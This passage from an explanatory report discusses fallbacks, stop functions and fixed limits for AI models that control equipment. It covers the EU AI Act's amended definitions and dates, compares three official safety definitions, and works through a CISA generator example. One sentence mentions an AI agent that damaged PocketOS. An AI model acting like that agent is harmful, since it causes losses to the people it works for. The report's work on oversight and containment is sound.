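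The white paper contains no results for any language model, so it is unknown how often good diagnoses come with bad advice. Misra and colleagues list tests of leading models as a next step. They have written profiles for only two plants, the reactor and the column. The program always gives the same verdict for the same record and settings, but the quality of that verdict depends on the procedures and safety limits that people write into the plant's profile. For now, ADMITBench tests advice before deployment and does not screen the advice a model gives to a working plant.

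### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main safety requirements do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component.

A component now qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure may endanger the health and safety of people or property. It has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The regulation's introduction explains that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance have no safety function.

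These two routes can lead to different results. A model that adjusts a boiler to save fuel is meant to improve performance, so it has no safety function. But if its failure could cause the boiler to burst, it seems to qualify by the second route. A provider who read only the explanation might wrongly conclude that the model was exempt.

Two articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal directly with fallbacks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, where appropriate, halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The safe state matters most, because cutting the power to an insulin pump or to a car on a motorway would not achieve it.

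Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they can choose another method.

Neither article specifically requires an automatic gate between a model and its actuator. A stop button works only if somebody presses it, and Knight's staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Designers of fast systems would need automatic limits as well.

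The EU had planned to apply these requirements from 2 August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment and education as examples. The 2024 Act also lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the model at the waterworks could belong here.
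- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that already come under EU safety law.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Commission may also limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply where a product law already gives equal protection.

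Articles 14 and 15 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law. These additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission has written them, a manufacturer of factory robots cannot know exactly what kind of stop function or fallback the law will require.

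### Three official tests, and a generator

Officials and expert bodies define safety in slightly different ways, and the definitions affect which models seem to need confinement.

| Definition | People | Property | Environment | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies: safety-critical system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether a failure can cause physical harm |
| CISA: functional safety | Yes | Yes | Not named | Whether the equipment under control can cause harm |
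| European Union: safety component | Yes | Yes | Not named | The provider's purpose, or the danger if the component fails |

All three are mainly about physical danger. Knight's loss was purely financial and would not count as a safety failure under the National Academies' or CISA's definition, yet US brokers have had compulsory limits since 2011. The NCSC's 2023 guidelines go further than any of the three, treating AI security risks as critical if an attack could cause physical or reputational damage, a serious loss of business, a leak of confidential data or legal trouble. An attack that did to PocketOS what the agent did would meet that test.

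The wording matters a lot in borderline cases. CISA describes a fictional plant that wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The only risk listed in the example is replacing parts too early, which wastes money. But the model can also miss a failing part. If staff have stopped regular inspections because they trust the model, the generator may break apart beside a technician.

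Under the National Academies' definition, the whole arrangement is safety-critical if a missed warning can lead to that injury. CISA's definition also covers it, even though the model only gives advice, because the generator can hurt people. The model meets the EU's definition if its provider sells it to prevent dangerous breakdowns, because that gives it a safety function. If the provider sells it to save money, it meets the definition only if a missed warning counts as endangering people. A model that meets the definition is high-risk only if it also falls into one of the Act's regulated categories.

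Suppose instead that the generator stands alone on a remote site, and the worst likely result of a breakdown is a fuel leak into a protected river. The National Academies' definition still covers this, but the other two do not mention the environment, so they would cover the leak only if it also threatened people or property. Because a river needs protection whether or not a regulation mentions it, the broadest definition is the safest for a designer deciding whether to add a gate.

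An easy solution is for the plant to let the model bring inspections forward but never postpone them. If the normal interval is six months, the plant inspects after two months when the model recommends two, but still inspects after six when it recommends nine. If the model fails to warn of a fault, the technician is then no worse off than without the model.

### Do fixed limits block useful systems?

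This limit also prevents the plant from saving money on generators that could safely run for nine months. The NCSC warned in 2022 that restricting a model from outside may limit its advantages. Frueh reports that George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' committee, sees a difference in outlook behind this problem: safety engineers restrict a system to conditions in which they can make it safe, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

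Some limits barely interfere with normal operation. Brokers can replay a year of past orders and set the limit on total exposure somewhat above the highest legitimate total. This limit blocks nothing on an ordinary day but stops a runaway program within a minute or so. The objection is stronger when a model is valuable because it does things the old system never did, as with the nine-month interval.

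A fixed limit can be widened later, which is why Google started its cooling model in a narrow range. The generator plant could record every case in which the model recommended waiting longer than six months, and check what the six-month inspection found. If 300 such inspections reveal no dangerous wear, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of these generators have it at six months. That does not show that they would be safe at nine months, so the plant should try seven first.

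This takes patience. With 50 generators and two inspections a year, the plant would need at least three years to collect 300 results.
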